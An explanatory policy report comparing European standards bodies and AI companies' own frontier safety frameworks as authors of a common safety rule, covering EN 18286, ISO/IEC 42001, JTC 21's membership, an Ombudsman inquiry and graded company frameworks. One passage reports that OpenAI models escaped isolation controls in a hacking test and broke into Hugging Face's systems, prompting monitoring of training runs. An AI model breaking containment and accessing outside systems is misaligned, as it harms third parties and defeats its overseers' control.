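# Standards bodies or AI companies: who should write the common safety rule for frontier AI

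## How standards bodies and AI companies write safety rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for a user. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, so developers test their models for dangerous abilities and restrict what the models will do. No single rule covers how they all should do this. The leading companies follow safety documents they wrote themselves. The organisations that write technical standards for toys and electrical equipment have begun to write standards for AI, and some of these will have legal effect in the European Union. Governments have also produced guidance and codes. People disagree about who should write the common rule, and they often have different kinds of rule in mind.

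### How a European standard comes about

A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards by committee, public comment and vote. The best-known international ones are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* defines a standard as a text that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised organisation. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group with an interest in the standard.

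A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, depends on such standards for much of its detail. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that the legislators specified the safety outcomes that providers must achieve and left the methods to technical experts, who can revise a standard when the state of the art changes.

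The procedure starts when the European Commission sends a provisional draft of its request to the standards bodies, and CEN-CENELEC asks their technical committees for comments. After representatives of the EU governments approve the text, the Commission issues it with a delivery date and a list of the legal requirements to cover. The standards bodies may refuse, but they usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the date. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

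A technical committee then does the drafting. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts join through the national standards organisations, receive no pay from CEN or CENELEC, and may not reveal the contents of working drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment but do not draft. The committee prefers to build on existing ISO and IEC texts, and writes new ones where those do not match the Act.

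The completed draft goes to public enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks by default. Anyone with an interest may comment through a national standards organisation. That organisation weighs the views of industry, public authorities and civil society in its country, then approves, disapproves or abstains in a weighted vote. Companies and campaign groups cannot vote themselves. CEN's rules require the committee to reach a decision on every comment. When countries ask for opposite changes, as sometimes happens, the committee can drop the contested material, Pouget and colleagues note, but the standard may then cover less than the Commission requested.

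If the draft passes the enquiry without technical changes, the committee may send it straight to publication. Otherwise the national members hold a second, formal vote, after which nobody may alter the technical content. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* requires two counts of the votes, one for all members and one for a subset called "Blue-type" members. If the counts conflict and discussion doesn't settle the matter, the subset decides. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. Every national member must adopt it and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, and a review follows within five years.

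A published standard carries a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. Whoever follows the cited standard is then taken to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission can cite a standard only after assessing that it satisfies the original request and matches the law. The Commission describes the effect of citation as a shift in the burden of proof. A provider that follows the standard need not argue from first principles that its system is lawful, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to show that it is not.

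The presumption of conformity has two limits that matter for frontier AI. First, Article 40 of the EU AI Act grants it only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", so following a standard on data quality creates no presumption about human oversight. Second, the standards now in preparation concern high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, or as safety parts of regulated products. Article 40 also applies to general-purpose AI models, but for those the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption.

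A harmonised standard stays voluntary even after it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may instead interpret the Act itself and rely on legal advice or an industry guide, but it then gives up the presumption of conformity and must make its own case that it complies. For most firms that is a strong reason to follow the standard, which is why control over its text is worth contesting.

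### How a company framework comes about

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company drafts it, approves it and can amend it alone. The company may consult outsiders, but it does not need competitors to agree, and it holds no public enquiry or outside vote.

Most of these frameworks go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Evaluating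 AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve frameworks.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments, which called for each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK and South Korean governments secured this promise but set no thresholds themselves. Each company was to define its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so two signatories could comply fully and still stop at quite different levels of risk.

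The commitments also let a company change its approach if it publicly explained why. Companies have done so. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, and five of the nine date from February 2026 or later. A European standard might not reach its first scheduled review over the same period. Quick revision lets a company correct a rule that new evidence has made outdated, but it also lets the company loosen a rule that has become inconvenient. Only the published reasons help an outsider tell which has happened.

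The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of companies' safety practices, found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. But a law can require a company to have a framework and still let the company choose the thresholds.

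### Three kinds of rule

People use the word "standard" for different kinds of rules. Some govern an organisation's processes, such as who must assess a risk, what records to keep and who signs off, but set no limit on what the product may do. ISO 14001 does this for environmental management, and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. The AI Act leaves room for such rules. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", and a standard could specify which experts make that judgement and whom they consult. A company could follow such a rule fully and still release a product that other people think dangerous.

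A testing rule specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same product get comparable results. Aircraft makers work under such rules. A testing rule for AI would specify which questions to ask a model, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, and what to compare its answers with. Someone would still have to decide what to do about the results.

A limit makes that decision in advance. In food safety, for example, experts set a maximum lead content in parts per million, and a food that exceeds it fails. The closest equivalent in frontier AI is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of AI helping with biological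 and chemical weapons.

Pouget and colleagues doubt that the European committee can write numerical limits for high-risk AI. The lead limit rests on long experience with products that change little, whereas the AI Act covers many kinds of systems with no such history. They expect standards that prescribe processes and rely on expert judgement to carry them out. If they are right, much of the argument about who should write "the standard" is really about what it would contain. A committee may be able to write a sound rule on record-keeping but unable to decide how much knowledge of virology is too much. A company that knows its own model well enough to devise a good test for this has an obvious interest in where the limit falls.

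### Three answers to the question of authorship

Some argue that formal standards bodies should write the common rule because a European standard has to reflect the agreement of industry, public authorities and civil society across many countries. The European Commission adds that harmonised standards give companies legal certainty and build trust in their products.

Supporters of company-written rules reply that the rule must keep up with the technology. When OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, its vice-president Anna Makanju welcomed their "emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science". In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that testing now needs a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

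The third view is that a public body should turn what companies have learned in practice into one text for all of them, as the Commission has done with its code of practice and the US standards agency NIST with its draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. The complaint behind this view is that, as the US policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) puts it, "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". The proposal would go further than codifying company practice by having NIST and other agencies define the hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires.

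Events in 2026 made these categories harder to separate. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, and that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Despite its name, the planned authority belongs with the company-written rules, because the firms subject to it would be its founders. In October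 the White House and leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path towards self-regulation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control or companies left to their internal systems.

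The common rule may also need more than one author. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about what in advanced AI should be standardised, when and by whom. They conclude that formal bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, which are well established and suit general rules on process and management. They would leave "leading-edge" matters, such as new methods for testing models, to industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, which can write detailed technical specifications faster. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, so one on testing could be out of date by the time it is published. Roberts and Ziosi also argue that a standard for advanced models needs a further layer of specifications beneath it, whereas a shipping container can be built and tested from a standard that gives its dimensions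 and strength.

They do not think that companies would do the whole job without some outside pressure. Internet firms had to agree on common protocols or their products would not have connected, but an AI model works without a shared safety standard, and the harm from a weak standard falls largely on people outside the company. The interviews concerned bias in language models, so they are indirect evidence about weapons or cyberattacks. The argument about incentives applies fairly easily to those risks, but the proposed division of labour has not been tested on a case where the detailed specification is itself disputed.

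Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, distinguishes the text of a rule from what makes it effective. By standards he means a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", whether or not a standards body has adopted it. He observes that formal standards can go largely unread, partly because many are paywalled. He adds that developers need incentives to comply, and outsiders need evidence that they do, from published results, external assessors and protected whistleblowers. Brundage would like Congress to fine violators, but he is open to an industry body developing the standards in close contact with daily practice. On his account, one can accept a rule drafted by a company without letting the company enforce it.

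Suppose a company is testing a new model before release and finds that a novice with no laboratory training gets markedly further towards a biological weapon with the model than with a search engine and a library. Specialists call this difference the marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Nobody outside the company knows the result. Proposed rules could differ on whether the company had to run the test, and on whether they fix how much help is too much or leave that to the company's judgement. They could also differ on whether the company may release the model as planned, must add safeguards and test again, or must keep the model back, and on whether it must inform a public authority.

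## The case for formal standards bodies, and their record on AI

The main reason to give the common rule to a standards body is that its procedure makes it hard for one company to write the rule around its own product, and just as hard for that company to rewrite the rule when a release is running late. A European standard has to pass a committee, a public enquiry and a vote of national organisations, whereas a company can loosen its own frontier safety framework alone.

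A finished standard also gives outsiders a fixed text to check a company against. Before the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, it assesses the text against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests must be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. The presumption of conformity gives companies a commercial reason to accept a rule they did not choose.

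For AI, the evidence on whether this works in practice comes mostly from one committee, CEN and CENELEC's JTC 21.

### Three years to the first standard

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Act was then still a proposal, as the Commission's later request records, so the committee began drafting standards for a law that legislators could still change. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the adopted Act and dealt with high-risk AI systems.

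By then the work was late. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Part of the difficulty was the task itself, since fairness in hiring is harder to measure than the flammability of a toy. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell for the point that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights.

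In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional steps of giving six late drafts to a small drafting group and letting a draft go to publication after a positive vote at public enquiry, without a further vote. Members of the committee objected. These shortcuts weaken the case for using a standards body, because that case rests on broad drafting and repeated consent. The small group is quicker because fewer people have to agree, and without the last vote national members can no longer reject changes made after the enquiry.

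The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management. Its public enquiry ran for the normal 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to an updated post by Lumenova AI (2025), a vendor of AI governance tools. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Approval came a little over three years after the request, and legal effect almost three and a half years after it. The drafts on risk management, on accuracy and robustness, and on datasets are still unfinished.

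The delay pushed back the law's deadlines. Providers of high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring were due to meet the Act's requirements from August 2026, and providers of systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products from August 2027. Most of the standards meant to explain those requirements did not exist, so Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to move the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies gained time to prepare, but job applicants and others affected by these systems must wait up to 16 months longer for the protections.

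Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to use this power. It preferred to keep supporting the committee, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

This work applies to a frontier model only when someone builds the model into a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and the duties then attach to that system. Standards for general-purpose models are a separate project that has been postponed.

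### What EN 18286 covers

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, meaning a documented set of responsibilities and procedures for ensuring that its products comply with the law. EN 18286 sets out what such a system must contain. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a larger set of standards on topics including risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

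CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, requires top management to assign responsibility for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to each system, turn them into verifiable design specifications, and test the system before putting it on the market. It must also control its suppliers, monitor the system in use, and have procedures for reporting serious incidents. Records must be clear enough for an auditor to follow and available to the authorities.

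The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to have a risk management system but leaves the system's contents to a companion standard. Under a table at the end of the draft, which matches clauses to articles of the Act, the provider gets the presumption of conformity on this point only if its risk management also complies with Article 9. Until the companion standard is finished and cited, a provider can rely on EN 18286 for its procedures but must show for itself that it has managed the risks properly.

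Some of the protections that industry critics care about most are optional in the draft. A provider "should consider" consulting affected people about fundamental rights, and it "can" set up a confidential channel for staff to report concerns. In standards, only "shall" creates a requirement, so a company could skip both and still conform.

Outsiders can audit the rule more easily than a company's compliance with it. The company's records go to auditors and authorities, and Corporate Europe Observatory points out that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own conformity. Even reading the rule usually costs money. DIN (2026), the German standards organisation, sells its edition of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros.

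### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Commission's verdict

JTC 21 could build on ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, which ISO and IEC published in 2023. Organisations anywhere in the world can seek certification under it. Clauses 4 to 10 require an organisation to work out its context and who has an interest in its AI, secure the commitment of its leaders, and plan for risks. It must then provide staff and resources, carry out the plans, check how well they worked and correct what went wrong. Other ISO management standards use the same sequence, so a firm already certified for information security will find the structure familiar.

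An annex adds a reference list of 38 controls, which are specific measures on subjects such as AI policy, data, impact assessment, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. The organisation decides which controls it needs to address its risks, compares its choice with the annex, and records a justification for each control it includes or leaves out.

An independent certification body, rather than ISO itself, examines the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples records, then certifies that the management system meets the standard within a stated scope. The certificate has some value for a customer who wants to know whether a supplier assesses its risks and follows its own procedures, but the auditor does not measure what a model can do.

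The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act and judged it unsuitable. It explained in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its reply to the Ombudsman added that the two management systems have different overall objectives. The ISO standard helps an organisation pursue its own aims responsibly, while Article 17 is meant to make a provider comply with the Act, whatever its aims.

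This contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess how its AI affects individuals and society. But the organisation weighs those effects within a system built around its own objectives. The European draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It also redefines "quality" to mean meeting the legal requirements, leaving out the customer expectations included in ISO's general quality standard.

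The Commission's verdict changed the purpose of the standard more than its form, since JTC 21 still kept much of the older text. Several passages of the draft are marked as modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001, and one, on documenting failures to meet a requirement, is marked as identical. A table of corresponding clauses lists counterparts for most of the draft, but none for the strategy for regulatory compliance.

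### The two standards and the biological-weapon case

The company in the earlier example, whose new model gives a novice significant help towards a biological weapon, could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would need a process for assessing AI risks and their effects on society, but the standard would not require it to run a trial with novices or measure the marginal risk. After the assessment, the company would have to decide how to treat the risk, and its designated managers could accept any remaining risk. An auditor could object if the company skipped the assessment or ignored its own criteria. If it did the assessment and followed its criteria, it could release the model and keep its certificate, and the standard would not require it to tell a public authority.

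EN 18286 would not normally apply, because dangerous biological knowledge alone does not make a general-purpose assistant a high-risk AI system. If the company followed the enquiry draft anyway, it would have to write test plans for the system's intended purpose and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the draft defines as unintended use that can result from predictable human behaviour. Asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen plausibly qualifies. The plans would have to contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures for accepting the results, and the company would have to keep written evidence of what it found.

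But the company chooses the limits. If it had set a strict one, the trial would show that the system failed the company's own requirements, and the company would have to take corrective action in proportion to the severity. The draft also requires a provider to inform the market surveillance authority about a system that fails to conform and presents a risk. If the company had set a lenient limit, the same trial would count as a pass. The advantage over an informal process is that an inspector could see which limit the company chose and whether it changed that limit after seeing the result.

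If a provider built the same model into a hiring tool, EN 18286 would apply in full, with legal consequences, but the provider's tests would naturally focus on hiring. The standard therefore has the most force where the biological risk is least likely to come up. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for a different purpose, so this isn't a flaw in the standard, but it means the committee's record offers almost no direct evidence on whether a standards body could set a capability threshold.

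### Who sits on JTC 21

The case for standards bodies also assumes that no single interest controls the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. Because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, the group searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, for people who claimed to take part, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four current employees of Microsoft and four of IBM.

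According to the European Commission, however, a questionnaire within the committee showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The inclusiveness task group, chaired by a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation, launched the questionnaire in March 2025.

Neither count covers the whole committee. The campaign group could find only people who mention the committee online, and consultants with services to sell have more reason than most to do that. The Commission told the group that its own list contained more than 200 experts, so the search missed more than a quarter of them. The questionnaire's results depended on who answered and how they described themselves. The Commission's summary doesn't give the response rate or a figure for each category, and the full results are on a platform closed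 to the public.

The same people may also fall into different categories in the two counts. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with corporations because their clients may be technology firms. In the questionnaire, some consultants may have chosen the category for independents, which the Commission's summary does not define. Moving the 24 consultants out of the corporate group lowers its share of the 143 from 55% to 38%, so both findings could be roughly right. Settling the matter would require knowing who the consultants work for, which they do not have to declare publicly.

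Companies' influence depends on more than the number of experts they send. A multinational can join the national standards organisation of every country where it has a branch, and so place experts in several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and "all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. These accounts come from a few participants, some of them unnamed, but the incentives they describe are clear enough.

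However, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for the quality-management and risk-management standards. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU funds some of this participation. On average, ANEC receives 1.37 million euros a year and the trade union confederation receives 366,000 euros, for standards work of all kinds.

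The treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 also counts against outright capture. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. But the Commission refused to accept the international text on quality management. Large firms have more people and time to spend on the committee than their critics. No one has shown whether they used that advantage to weaken EN 18286, and outsiders can't easily find out because the minutes are closed.

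In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and defended this as a feature of highly technical work. It repeated the defence to the Ombudsman a year later. It argued that turning legal requirements into specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, which would require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would shut out anyone who provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to ban experts with conflicts of interest, but it is not a reason to exempt them from naming their employers.

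### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she asked the Commission to reconcile this position with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested in that case.

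The Commission accepted the duty to monitor, and has seven officials following JTC 21. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment does not require it to disclose drafts, minutes or agendas. By that reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when its reference appeared there in October 2026, and the Commission would now have to disclose it on request, even though national organisations sell copies.

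The Commission defended confidentiality for everything earlier in the process. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission said that releasing preparatory material would harm the two bodies' commercial interests, and that it could not supply the members' affiliations because the platform shows only which national organisation appointed each expert. The Commission, which monitors the committee, therefore has no official record of how many of its members work for AI companies.

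Anjinho was not satisfied on this point. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), she noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

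The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase the participation of civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

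The finding clears the Commission of failing in its duties. It does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Commission's request for the AI standards does oblige them to report every six months on how they have secured appropriate representation. A future request could also ask them to collect and publish the experts' affiliations, though they would be free to refuse it.

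## The case for company-written frameworks, and their record

A company can test its own model during training, when nobody outside the company has access to it. It also sees how the model behaves in use, knows what each safeguard costs, and employs many of the specialists who could design a better test. A committee such as JTC 21 would have to get most of this information and expertise from the companies. A company can also change its own rule in weeks, while JTC 21 needed three years to finish one standard on quality management.

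A security breach in July 2026 showed the value of inside knowledge. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that, during an internal test of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new safeguards for training. These required automated detectors to monitor every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) in which a model above a certain level of ability used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. An outside committee would have had trouble finding that figure, or judging whether a check that used less computing power would be enough.

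The breach also supports the worry that an early standard may lock in the wrong test. OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards before release once a model reached one level of ability, but required them during development only at a higher level. The breach came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A standard copied from the framework in 2025 would have concentrated on release, and a committee might have taken years to change it. But even OpenAI, with full access to its own models, discovered the gap only after they had broken into another company's systems.

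### From a test result to a decision

A framework begins with a list of risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each domain, it describes one or more capability thresholds, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it requires once a model reaches them. It also names who makes the decisions. METR's list of elements that frameworks share includes an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, since a less thorough test could miss a dangerous ability.

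OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also minimize those risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

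OpenAI has delayed work on a model to comply with a framework it wrote itself. On 7 August 2026 the company said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took these steps before confirming, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, that the model had reached the threshold, the first to do so.

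In the earlier example, a company's new model gives a novice significant help towards a biological weapon. Under a framework like OpenAI's that covers biology, the company would test for this ability and compare the result with its thresholds. If the result counted as High, the company could not release the model until it had added safeguards, such as filters that block requests about dangerous pathogens. If it counted as Critical, restrictions would begin while the model was still inside the company. Neither EN 18286 nor ISO/IEC 42001 is as specific, because neither attaches a consequence to a particular level of biological help. But the company itself would set the thresholds, run the trial and decide when it had reduced the risk "sufficiently", and its managers could overrule the advisory group.

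### Twelve frameworks graded

Other companies' frameworks are mostly less definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, grades the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one. Six other signatories had not published one. The researchers scored how fully each framework addressed 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, on a scale from 0 to 100% for each criterion. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions.

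| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and an account of how each could cause harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they work | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
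| Risk governance | Who decides, who audits them, and what the public learns | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. A common rule could score three times the present median by combining these provisions, each of which at least one company already accepts.

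The most serious gap for a common rule is the lack of measurable limits. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They write of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving a number or a concrete condition, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. Companies typically responded to the danger of people losing control of a model by describing planned research instead of safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

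Some of this reflects how the frameworks were graded. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading. SaferAI had helped write the framework of one company in the sample, G42, which came third with 24%. Rankings also depend on what the grader looks for. Meta finished a point above Google DeepMind in this grading, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

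A framework's score also doesn't measure what the company does, so a careful company with a terse framework can score lower than a company that ignores its detailed one. The finding about measurable limits is more reliable than the percentages, though, because anyone can check the text for a limit, and SaferAI published the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

### What frameworks and international standards lack

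*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led paper, compares five company frameworks with international standards on risk management. It mainly uses ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI. Campos and two other SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent check on the grading study.

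Under both the standards and the company frameworks, an organisation should assign responsibility, identify and assess its risks, decide what to do about them, and update its approach. The standards explain more clearly why each step matters. They make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body accountable for overseeing it. They also require enough staff and money for the work, which most frameworks leave vague or omit.

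Frameworks differ more from risk management standards in how they set thresholds. In a risk management standard, risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A framework typically sets a level of ability and requires safeguards above it, often without explaining how likely harm becomes at that level or why the threshold belongs there. In the biological-weapon case, a trial might show that novices complete twice as many steps with the model's help. The company still would not know how much more likely an attack had become, and a framework that bases a threshold directly on the trial hides that uncertainty.

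Unlike the standards, the frameworks name specific dangers to test for and set thresholds that trigger action. Some provide for outside experts to stress-test a model, which the standards rarely mention. Some also set up procedures for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 addresses explicitly.

Ziosi and colleagues would combine the two in a future standard for frontier AI. Companies would have to justify each threshold, connect it to the severity and likelihood of harm, and define the baseline if they measure marginal risk. They would also decide in advance which results lead to release, stronger safeguards or a halt. Outsiders would have much more to check, but the standard would not set a limit on acceptable risk, and a company could still defend a lenient threshold with a well-written justification.

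### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest test of whether a company keeps its own rule once doing so becomes difficult. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

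Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

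The argument has some force, because a pause by one careful company does little good if a careless one releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the promise. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post, cited an earlier essay about such commitments, which had promised delay "if needed". One commenter thought it would be odd if that had meant only when other companies delayed too. The essay had also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the industry.

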